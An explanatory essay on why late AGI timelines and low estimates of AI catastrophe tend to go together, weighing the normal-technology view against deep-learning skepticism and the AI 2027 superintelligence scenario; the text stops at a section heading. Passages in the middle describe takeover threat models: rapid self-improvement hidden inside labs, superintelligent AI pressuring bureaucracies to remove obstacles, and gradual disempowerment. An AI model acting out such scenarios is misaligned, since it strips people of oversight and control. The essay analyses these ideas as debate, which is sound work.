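# Why the same people expect advanced AI late and think it safe: the normal-technology view and skepticism about deep learning

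## The two skeptical views and the pattern they may explain

People who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work) to arrive late also tend to think that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, while people who expect it within a few years tend to be more worried. These views don't have to go together. Someone could expect AGI in 2075 and think it will probably kill everyone, or expect it next year and not be worried. People of both kinds exist, but they seem to be rarer than they would be if beliefs about timing and danger were unrelated.

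*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also thinks that the language models most of the industry is building will never reach real intelligence. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a September 2026 post reproduced in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). His estimate assumes that very powerful AI could arrive within that decade.

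A person's view of what AI is may lead them both to expect advanced AI late and to think it safe. Two views could have this effect, and commentators often lump them together as "AI skepticism", though a person can hold either without the other. The normal-technology view is that AI, like electricity, is a powerful general-purpose technology that people can keep under control and whose effects arrive over decades. Deep-learning skepticism is the view that today's neural-network methods will not reach general intelligence without new ideas.

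Both views contrast with the superintelligence view that AI may soon far exceed human abilities and act as an agent that people cannot control. The usual example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything during 2027. The scenario has one ending in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows.

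### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, named the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The word "normal" has misled many readers, but here it includes technologies like electricity and the internet. Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. He and Kapoor reject treating AI as something like a separate species that will decide its own future.

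"AI as Normal Technology" presents the idea in its title as a description, a prediction and a prescription. It describes current AI as a tool and says that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence is inaccurate. It predicts that this will stay true for the foreseeable future and that transformative economic and social effects will take decades. Its prescription is that people should treat AI as a tool and keep control of it, which the paper claims needs neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. Evidence can count against the description and the prediction, but it's harder to say what would count against the prescription. The prescription also affects the prediction, because whether AI remains a controlled tool depends partly on whether people act to keep it one.

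Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome without attaching probabilities, so they have no published estimate of the chance of catastrophe to compare with Yampolskiy's or Hubinger's. Their place in the pattern therefore rests on their arguments. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, writing about a conversation with Narayanan, said that Narayanan finds the fear of AI running amok overblown because he regards AI as a normal technology.

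Narayanan and Kapoor denied being AI skeptics in 2025, and Narayanan did so again in Seoul. They explained why most clearly after OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, when many people found the model disappointing and interest in the normal-technology essay surged. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called this reaction strange because their slow timelines do not depend on capabilities stalling. They expect the effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. So neither a weak release nor a breakthrough the next day should change how many people agree with them.

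This position depends on a distinction between deployment and diffusion. Deployment means making an AI capability available to users, which a company can now do for hundreds of millions of people almost instantly. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use, including the changes in habits, organizations and law that its use requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those changes to remain slow.

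Their denial of skepticism is accurate for continued progress, but they also think superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. A believer in the superintelligence view would reasonably call that skepticism about how far AI can go.

### Doubts about deep learning

LeCun and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, do expect current methods to fall short. The label "deep-learning skeptic" doesn't quite fit LeCun, since he helped invent deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data). His doubts are about large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Dina (2026) reported from a Paris conference, in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, that LeCun considers these models useful and good with sequences of symbols, but left Meta to build "world models", a different kind of AI that would understand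 the physical world as a child or an animal does. Marcus ruled out AGI in 2026 or 2027 in a list of forecasts, *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, and expected work on new approaches to pick up.

Neither Marcus nor LeCun thinks machine intelligence is impossible. Marcus told an audience in December 2025 that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised but that AGI could, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that superintelligence will presumably come eventually. People who hold this view expect AGI late because they think one or more ideas are missing, and it's hard to predict when someone will have them. LeCun has staked a company on already having a good one. A deep-learning skeptic could, without contradiction, expect AGI fairly soon by another route.

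For some of these writers, the reason to expect advanced AI late is also the reason to think it safe. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport (2026) points out that the Anthropic employees who fear extinction are afraid of superintelligent systems, and that nobody knows how to build such systems or whether they are possible. If they are possible, he writes, they are many technical innovations away.

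LeCun reasons in a similar way. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Eleven days later he gave reasons at an event in Seoul, which 박 (2026) covered in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. LeCun said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that no superpowered system can suddenly appear and take over because AI advances gradually and in many areas. He thus treats gradual progress as a reason to expect both no abrupt arrival and no takeover.

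Marcus fits the pattern less neatly. He believes that nobody can really align language models, that is, make them reliably do what people intend, and he regards many AI risks as real. In his headline, he claims only that AI will not kill everyone by 2030. He also doubts that even a hostile superintelligence would manage to kill every human, but that argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

### Two dates and two probabilities

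The two camps mean different things by "late". The word can refer to a capability date, when AI systems first have a stated level of ability, or to an impact date, when the use of AI transforms the economy or society.

AI Futures, the group behind the 2027 scenario, gives a good example of a capability date in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will exist. An Automated Coder exists once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it can differ a good deal from the most likely year. Kokotajlo and colleagues have said that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published the scenario, and that their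 medians were somewhat later. The Automated Coder forecast concerns what software can do inside one kind of company, and does not cover when anything will change for a school or a shipping firm.

Suppose two people agree that by 2030 an AI system will read scans, write up notes and plan treatment as well as a good doctor. One expects hospitals to hand over most of this work by 2033, because the software is cheap and anyone can run another copy. The other doesn't expect this until 2065, because hospitals would first have to reorganize their wards, insurers would have to settle who pays for mistakes, and legislatures would have to rewrite the licensing laws. Their impact dates are 32 years apart even though they agree on the capability date.

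Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that advanced capabilities will arrive early and still expect their economic impact to come late. LeCun and Marcus expect the capabilities themselves to arrive later, so they must also expect a later impact, since a technology can't transform the economy before it exists. Researchers who try to measure the pattern but ask only when AGI will arrive could easily group a believer in normal technology with people who have short timelines.

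The danger side needs two terms as well. A catastrophe probability is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster by a stated date. Conditional risk is the chance of catastrophe by the stated date, given that AGI has arrived by then. If one ignores disasters caused by AI that falls short of AGI, the two are related like this:

catastrophe probability = chance of AGI by the date × conditional risk

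Suppose two people both think that if AGI arrives by 2050, there is a 20% chance it causes a catastrophe. The first gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by then, so their overall probability of catastrophe is 18%. The second gives it a 20% chance, so theirs is 4%. The second person sounds much calmer, but the two agree about how dangerous AGI would be. A third person, who is nearly certain that AGI will arrive by 2050 but thinks the chance it causes a catastrophe is only 4%, also ends up at about 4% overall. We therefore can't tell from someone's overall probability alone whether they doubt that AGI will arrive by 2050 or doubt that it would be dangerous.

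### A common cause and its rivals

A common cause is a factor that produces two things, so they occur together even though neither causes the other. Rain, for example, wets the road and leads drivers to turn on their windscreen wipers, but turning the wipers on or off does not change whether the road is wet.

A single view about AI, for instance that progress is gradual and people stay in charge throughout, may lead people both to expect AGI late and to think it safe. If so, when someone changes their AGI date for a reason that leaves this view intact (say, chip factories produce more than expected), their estimate of conditional risk should hardly change. Among people who share the view, those who expect AGI later should also be no less worried than those who expect it sooner.

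Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of their position offers evidence both for and against a common cause. In their guide, they describe worldviews as tight bundles, in which assumptions, ways of reading evidence and predictions reinforce each other. That is roughly how a common cause would look to someone who held the views. But they also say there that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap once a reader grants a few basic premises, chiefly the one about superintelligence. The economic argument is that better capabilities won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first aligning it. They write that a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other, and their economic claims seem to have been better received.

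Narayanan's more recent remarks suggest a closer connection. In a note from September 2026, he argued that even when AI can do every task that people know how to specify, the work between the tasks will still need humans. He expects this human bottleneck to prevent any sudden jump and calls it essential for remaining in control. He says it could be removed by "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems in a closed loop, each round speeding up the next. In 2025 he and Kapoor had said that self-improvement was not a crux for them, meaning a question whose answer would change their estimates, although they conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework as correct unless and until some such discontinuity occurs. If a single development would threaten both the slow timeline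 and the confidence in control, the two presumably depend on the same assumption.

The pattern has other possible explanations, and more than one could be true. A late arrival might lower the risk because it leaves more years for safety research and for governments to prepare. In that case the date affects the risk directly, so no third factor is needed to explain why the two beliefs go together, and a skeptic who became convinced that AGI was coming in 2030 should become more worried. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the size of this effect as depending on how quickly alignment work would reduce the risk from its starting level. Extra time may also bring risks, and the paper considers war and a "hardware overhang", a stock of computing power that new software could suddenly exploit.

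When a question asks about catastrophe by 2100, people who think AGI may not arrive by then give a lower estimate because they multiply the risk by a smaller probability of arrival, as in the example above. Asking for conditional risk removes most of this effect. But suppose AGI carries a 1% chance of catastrophe every year once it exists. If it arrives in 2030, the risk accumulates over 70 years to about 50% by 2100. If it arrives in 2090, the risk accumulates over only ten years, to just under 10%, even though the technology is equally dangerous. A fairer question would ask about a fixed period after arrival, such as the first thirty years.

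People may also copy both beliefs from their peers, in which case holding them would depend more on where people work and who their friends are than on arguments.

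## The argument from slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because they think a new capability must first pass through four stages, each slowed by something different. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people start using them, and eventually organizations, laws and norms adjust. They adapted this scheme from the classic theory of how innovations spread.

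Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the difference between invention, innovation and diffusion with an example from law. The next version of a large language model is an invention. A better legal research tool that runs on the model is an innovation, and diffusion occurs when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion in two, because it is much easier for a lawyer to learn to use the tool than for a profession to rewrite its rules around it. The table follows Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

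| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation in products | AI code editors | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
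| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

People arguing about the speed of AI often use a measure of one stage as evidence about another. For example, a benchmark score is evidence about methods, but it is very little evidence about whether law firms have reorganized.

### What slows each stage

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor criticize AI researchers for converging on the same ideas. The field sidelined neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has now dominated for most of a decade despite well-known limitations. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble catching on in fields that publish more papers. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years. But the slow-adoption argument doesn't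 depend on any of this, since it is meant to hold however fast methods improve.

Products lag behind methods because a model that does well on a test may still be useless at work. AI can pass the bar exam, to use Narayanan's example, but a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions. High-stakes products also lag because developers can improve them only by trying them out in the world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself, and its losses did no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same wherever AI has to learn by experimenting on people, as in drug testing or economic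 policy.

If so, the later stages hold back the earlier ones too. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside commentary on the paper, takes it to mean that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one.

Even when a tool is free and available to everyone at once, early adoption is slow because people have to change their habits and learn what the tool is bad at. People are even more careful where mistakes are serious. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime or a child will suffer maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, usually simple regressions, and none used a transformer.

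They think this caution is often justified. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. Regulators also enforce caution. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses.

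Adaptation is the stage whose timing is hardest to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that individual habits change slowly but fairly predictably, whereas nobody can say when a rigid institution will reform. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems caused by failing to modernize it have become obvious.

Their main historical case is the electrification of factories, for which they rely on the economic historian Paul David. Electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners found that electricity didn't make their plants much more efficient, so the delay wasn't simply stubbornness. A steam-powered factory typically ran its machines off one engine through shafts and belts, and an owner who just swapped the engine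 for an electric motor kept the old layout. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line. They also had to reorganize the work, which took a lot of experimenting across many industries. Because workers now had more autonomy, firms had to hire and train them differently.

The electrification of factories shows that a technology can be useful and widespread for decades before it raises productivity much. It is weaker evidence about how long AI will take, because AI might help people redesign their workplaces around it, which the dynamo couldn't do.

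### A 20-year example

Suppose it takes 20 years to get from a new AI method to a transformed industry. Invention takes five of those years, and the other three stages take 15. Now suppose AI systems take over AI research and make invention ten times faster. The five years shrink to six months, and the whole process takes

5 ÷ 10 + 15 = 15.5 years.

So making one stage ten times faster makes the whole process less than a third faster. Even if invention took no time, the other stages would still take 15 years. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

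Narayanan and Kapoor argue that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own technical design, can't overcome many of the limits on AI's power, because those limits lie outside the AI systems. A system that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for, say, a five-year drug trial to end, or for a legislature to decide who is liable for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many of these limits *should* lie outside the systems, so their claim is partly a recommendation.

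They also think AI tends to speed up the wrong parts of a workflow. In their experience, the steps AI can handle are rarely the bottleneck, because earlier software has already made them fast. The bottlenecks persist because of regulation or other outside constraints. Some gains also cancel out. For example, if AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many motions, neither is better off and the court is busier.

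The arithmetic assumes that the stages come one after another, which is too simple. Firms reorganize while the models are still improving, and this overlap shortens the process. But if progress takes several rounds, and each must wait for the previous one to reach users, the process could take longer than 20 years. A more important assumption is that faster invention leaves the other 15 years unchanged, and most of the dispute with the superintelligence camp is about this assumption.

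### From slow adoption to safety

So far the argument concerns only when AI will have its impact. To reach a conclusion about danger, Narayanan and Kapoor add the premise that risks, like benefits, materialize when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. If so, companies, hospitals and legislatures have many chances to step in between a new capability and any harm. They conclude that people should worry less about how fast capabilities develop and focus on how AI is deployed.

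They give the Flash Crash of 2010 as an example of regulators stepping in. US share prices plunged, and automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

In this example, though, the correction came after the harm. The same is true of the sepsis tool, whose faults emerged in hospitals rather than in testing. Learning from failures works well when people can recover from them, as they can from most failures of most technologies. But the probability of catastrophe concerns failures they can't recover from, and neither example provides much evidence about those.

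Slow institutions are also an uncertain source of safety. An authority that takes half a century to replace its air traffic control system may be just as slow to notice a new danger and write a rule about it. Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, but admit that the US federal government isn't known for being good at the work this involves.

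Scott Alexander, a doctor and writer, and his colleagues on the 2027 scenario argue against the paper in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They list problems that people could have tackled decades ago and didn't, including climate change, antibiotic resistance and the shortage of housing in big cities. Slow adoption gives people more time to make AI safe, but it reduces the risk only if they use that time. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't deny this, which is presumably why their view includes a prescription.

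### Ways around the slow stages

Alexander and his colleagues argue that the adopters who matter most are the AI companies themselves, followed by governments and militaries. The companies face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use AI, so not much stops them from using their latest models to build the next ones. Here the inventor is also the user, so most of the 15 years of waiting in the 20-year example disappear for this one use. The companies' research would continue at the same pace even if hospitals and courts ignored AI throughout.

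In that case slow adoption might even add to the danger. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organization RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, using language models to draft most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised. They describe a combination that some people find particularly worrying, in which capabilities improve rapidly inside laboratories while the wider economy changes slowly. Outsiders would see little of the progress until a company decided to deploy it. Institutions get time to react only if developers release each improvement before they make the next big one, which slow diffusion doesn't guarantee.

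Progress inside the laboratory could be slow for other reasons. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research from AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field, because hardware, data or theoretical insight would run short. That delay would also give institutions time, but it wouldn't depend on how quickly hospitals and law firms adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a system inside a laboratory would have to gain power in the outside world before it could do much damage, which may be right but is an argument about control rather than slow adoption.

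Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their 2026 essay that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They point to fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs to find its flaws. Fuzzers have been far better than people at some of this work for years, and anyone can download them, yet they are used mainly by defenders, who have better access to the systems being tested.

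Attackers still face some bottlenecks. Someone using AI to build a biological weapon would still need materials, specialized equipment and know-how that people gain only through practice. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, these obstacles lie outside the AI system, and governments can make them harder to get past, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Someone carrying out a cyberattack faces few obstacles of this sort.

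Defenders, however, do have to go through slow adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and their own theory predicts that organizations like these will be late to adopt new technology. They also say that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. So an attacker might have a new capability within months, while a school district could take years to buy the defense against it. Slow adoption may delay AI's economic effects, but it seems to make the risk of cyberattacks worse.

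A catastrophe could also result from ordinary adoption. In scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", companies and governments hand over one task after another to AI until people have little say in the economy, culture or politics. No system attacks anyone or seizes power. Slow adoption would delay this outcome but not prevent it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes these scenarios because the people in them put up no meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that every feedback in them makes things worse, whereas past societies have interpreted new technologies, fought over them and sometimes changed course. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since opposition needs time to organize and slow adoption would provide it. But that support depends on people noticing what they are losing while they still have the power to object.

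### Whether capable AI would speed up its own adoption

Alexander and his co-authors also dispute that adoption will be slow. They think the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious ones. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire specialists to install it and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot just types in the treatment plan and asks what is missing. Alexander says he and a growing number of his medical colleagues do this regularly, and he cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He and his co-authors attribute this to AI being general and in some ways humanlike, so that people can fit it into their work much as they would an assistant.

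In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most uses in risky professions are mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. They think it sensible to ask a chatbot to check a diagnosis, and they point out that doctors still face malpractice suits and professional codes. Many doctors can therefore use AI without medicine changing much, which seems a fair answer on the economic question but a weaker one on safety. When a doctor consults a general chatbot on her own initiative, no hospital committee has decided to adopt it, so one of the points of leverage is gone. Liability remains, but it applies only after a patient has been harmed.

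Alexander and his colleagues address the long feedback loops by saying that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. They suggest that self-driving cars took decades because current AI needs far more data than a person to learn the same thing. They see no reason why that should stay true, or why AI's efficiency should stop improving at the human level. *Lab vs. Life* mentions a similar idea, that an AI with superhuman coding skills might have picked up general abilities that let it advance in other areas without much feedback.

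This is a good reply to the self-driving example but a weaker one to the drug trial. A more efficient learner might need fewer trials and choose better drugs to test. But it would still take five years to find out whether patients are alive five years after treatment.

The two sides also use "gradual" differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to play a gradually increasing role in AI research, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander and his colleagues agree that there will be no such moment, but their forecasts are smooth curves that rise very steeply. They compare these curves to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous, though "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Progress without sudden jumps could therefore still be too fast for institutions to keep up.

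The most direct challenge to the 20-year example is that capable AI might shorten the other 15 years as well. Alexander and his colleagues expect AI companies with superintelligence to use it to remove the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Sarma and colleagues report a broader argument that highly capable systems might adapt themselves to each organization, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own deployment, while competition between companies and between countries pushes everyone to adopt them. AI might then be adopted faster than electricity was.

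Suppose invention becomes ten times faster and AI also makes the later stages twice as fast. The process then takes 0.5 + 7.5 = 8 years, instead of 15.5. To finish in five years, AI would have to cut the later stages from 15 years to 4.5, a little more than a threefold speed-up. That is less than the tenfold speed-up in research, but it would have to hold on average across product testing, retraining, construction and lawmaking.

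Those who expect slow diffusion doubt that AI could speed its own adoption, however capable it becomes. Sarma and colleagues list their reasons: regulators and insurers would still need convincing, robots and factories take time to build, and workers or voters may resist. Resistance is a difficult obstacle for the self-adoption argument because some of it would be a reaction to the same capabilities that are supposed to overcome it. For example, a legislature that uses AI to draft bills faster could also ban some uses of AI sooner.

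Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that Alexander mostly talked past them in his reply, because he and they see quite different cruxes in the disagreement. For instance, he was surprised that they barely mention recursive self-improvement, which he considers a crux and they don't. They didn't answer his reply point by point.

But both sides' views do seem to depend on whether a very capable AI could greatly shorten the stages that lie outside it. Alexander and his colleagues expect a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and they expect it to produce models so capable that any list of things AI can't do becomes irrelevant. If even such models couldn't shorten those stages much, self-improvement would matter much less to the economy than Alexander and his colleagues suppose. If the models could, Narayanan and Kapoor's timeline depends on whether self-improvement happens, and they would have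 to take it into account. Narayanan goes some way toward accepting this in his September 2026 note on "full" self-improvement.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence will gradually settle the dispute. Both sides can accept that AI has so far had little effect on the economy as a whole, because even technologies that turned out to be transformative had little effect at first. Those who expect fast diffusion are making a claim about systems much more capable than today's, so we may not find out who is right until we see how real institutions handle such systems.

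## The argument from the limits of deep learning

Slow adoption matters only once there is capable AI to adopt, and deep-learning skeptics doubt that today's methods will produce it. Their reasons are mostly technical. LeCun argues that errors accumulate in models that generate text piece by piece, and Marcus argues that neural networks fail on cases unlike their training data. François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and he long doubted that training bigger models on more text would produce it.

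All three have since had to account for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, and agents, which act over many steps and receive the results of their actions.

### Compounding errors

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. Researchers call such models autoregressive. LeCun pictures the correct answers to a question as a branching tree and supposes that at every token the model has some probability *e* of stepping off it. If the model can never get back on, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

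(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate *e* of 1% per step, a 100-step answer has no errors 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer has none about once in 23,000 attempts. Better training lowers *e*, but this only moves the problem to longer answers. At 0.1% per step, a 1,000-step answer has no errors 37% of the time, the same as a 100-step answer at 1%. LeCun concludes that developers can reduce the problem but can't eliminate it while models stay autoregressive.

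The best-known version of the error-compounding argument is in Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, according to *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), an essay on a Stanford computer-science site. The essay accepts the algebra but disputes its assumptions. The formula holds only if errors are independent and the system can't recover from them.

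LeCun conceded that the independence of errors is a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) discusses. The assumption greatly affects how often long answers are expected to be right. Suppose a model fully understands nine problems out of ten and makes no errors on them, but goes wrong at 10% of steps on the other one. Its average error rate is 1% per step, yet it gets at least 90% of its answers right, however long they are.

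Fridman also asked whether the process might correct itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argued that it already does, because a model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of error then rises and later falls, which can't happen in LeCun's formula.

We can put recovery into the formula. Say that a model which has gone wrong has a probability *r* of repairing the mistake at each later step. In the long run, the share of the time it spends on track is

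*r* ÷ (*e* + *r*).

If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a 10% chance per step of recovering once it has, its chance of being on track is about 91% after 100 steps and still about 91% after 1,000. Reasoning models do much of this repair as they work through a problem. Agents can also use outside feedback, such as a crash when they run a program they have written. Language models now write long mathematical proofs, which would be close to impossible if they could not correct their mistakes.

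But an agent can't undo every error. It can't unsend an email, and it may not be able to restore a database it has deleted. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and one error in a hundred is permanent, it makes a permanent error on 0.01% of steps and has only a 37% chance of finishing a 10,000-step task without one. So LeCun's formula still describes irreversible errors, but at a lower rate and over longer tasks. That is a reason to be careful about what agents may do unsupervised, but a much weaker reason to think they will never be capable.

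LeCun was still making this argument in September 2025, when he told an NYU seminar that auto-regressive language models are "doomed" and can't be made factual or controllable (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). In 2026 he has mostly argued instead that language models learn from the wrong material. At Brown University in April, he called the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He wants systems that learn from video, audio and scientific data, which are noisy in a way that text isn't. His company AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to build them.

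He gave his evidence at a summit in Paris, covered in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). Language models can pass the bar exam and write code, he said, but are essentially useless on signals from video or industrial sensors, which is why there are still no domestic robots and no cars that drive themselves everywhere. When Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, asked him whether today's models would lead to human-level intelligence, he answered "Absolutely no". (Gamble's firm has invested in AMI Labs, and LeCun obviously has a stake in the answer too.)

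This argument seems better than the one about compounding errors, because error correction doesn't answer it, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Writing software, breaking into computers and doing AI research are all work with symbols, which LeCun agrees language models are good at. A system that couldn't work in a kitchen could still do most of what the superintelligence camp worries about first.

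### Unfamiliar cases

Marcus's argument is older than language models. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that neural networks approximate functions, and that language models are extremely good at approximating how people use language. But he said that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function."

One of his experiments from 1998 shows the difference. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, so that an input of 1010 should give an output of 1010, but he used only even numbers in training. The networks learned to copy even numbers they hadn't seen before, but failed on odd numbers. A person would see at once that the rule is to copy the input. The networks failed because every even binary number ends in 0, so the connections leading to the last digit of the output had never had to produce a 1, and nothing the networks had learned about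 the other digits carried over to that one.

Handling outliers often means generalizing beyond the space of training examples. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus says neural networks find this hard because of what he calls the "localism" of their training. He thinks outliers are still a critical weakness of these networks after more than 25 years. Other researchers call the problem distribution shift.

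Unlike the networks of 1998, which had a single hidden layer, today's models have been trained on a large part of everything people have written. On Marcus's account, this broad training explains both their successes and their odd failures. Their inputs are rarely unlike the training data, but when they are, a model may do something no person would.

This is hard to test because few people outside the companies know what is in the training data. A skeptic can explain a model's failure by saying the problem was unfamiliar, and its success by saying something similar must have been in the data. Humans are also an imperfect standard. In a discussion of this kind of leap on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one commenter observed that people surely find it harder than ordinary generalization too, so a model's difficulty with it shows little on its own.

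Reasoning models offer a way around the problem, because a model can often break an unfamiliar task into familiar steps. Marcus doubted in 2025 that this helped much. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he sided with the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who had argued for years that the written reasoning of these models is less than it appears. He described reasoning models as the latest attempt to rescue language models from their inherent limitations.

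A more interesting way around this limit is to have the network write programs. A one-line program that copies its input works on odd numbers as well as even ones, so a network that can write it doesn't need to generalize from even to odd itself. Marcus has campaigned for nearly a decade for roughly this combination of neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, usually calling it "neurosymbolic" AI.

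In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which does something similar when it plays unfamiliar games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model invents a compact notation for the objects, the rules and its own plans. When the testers let it run code, it also wrote programs. For a maze game with guards, one program found routes, others handled combat and moving patrols, and another checked the model's predictions against what happened on the board.

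Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He felt "extraordinarily" vindicated that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of its surroundings. He said the key question was how robust this ability is, which nobody outside the company knew. He expected the model to do best where answers are easy to check and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

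Marcus says that Astra vindicates him. If he is right that symbolic world models were the missing idea, then OpenAI now has a version of it, and the main reason for expecting a long wait is mostly gone. If Astra is just more deep learning, then deep learning has gone further than he expected. Marcus can still say that the ability is brittle or that other ideas are missing, but he can't both count Astra as proof that he was right about what AI needed and expect a delay because nobody has built it.

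It would help to know in advance what Marcus would accept as AGI. After Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with him about Huang but also criticizes Marcus. It points out that he had helped write a definition of AGI and then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

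### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

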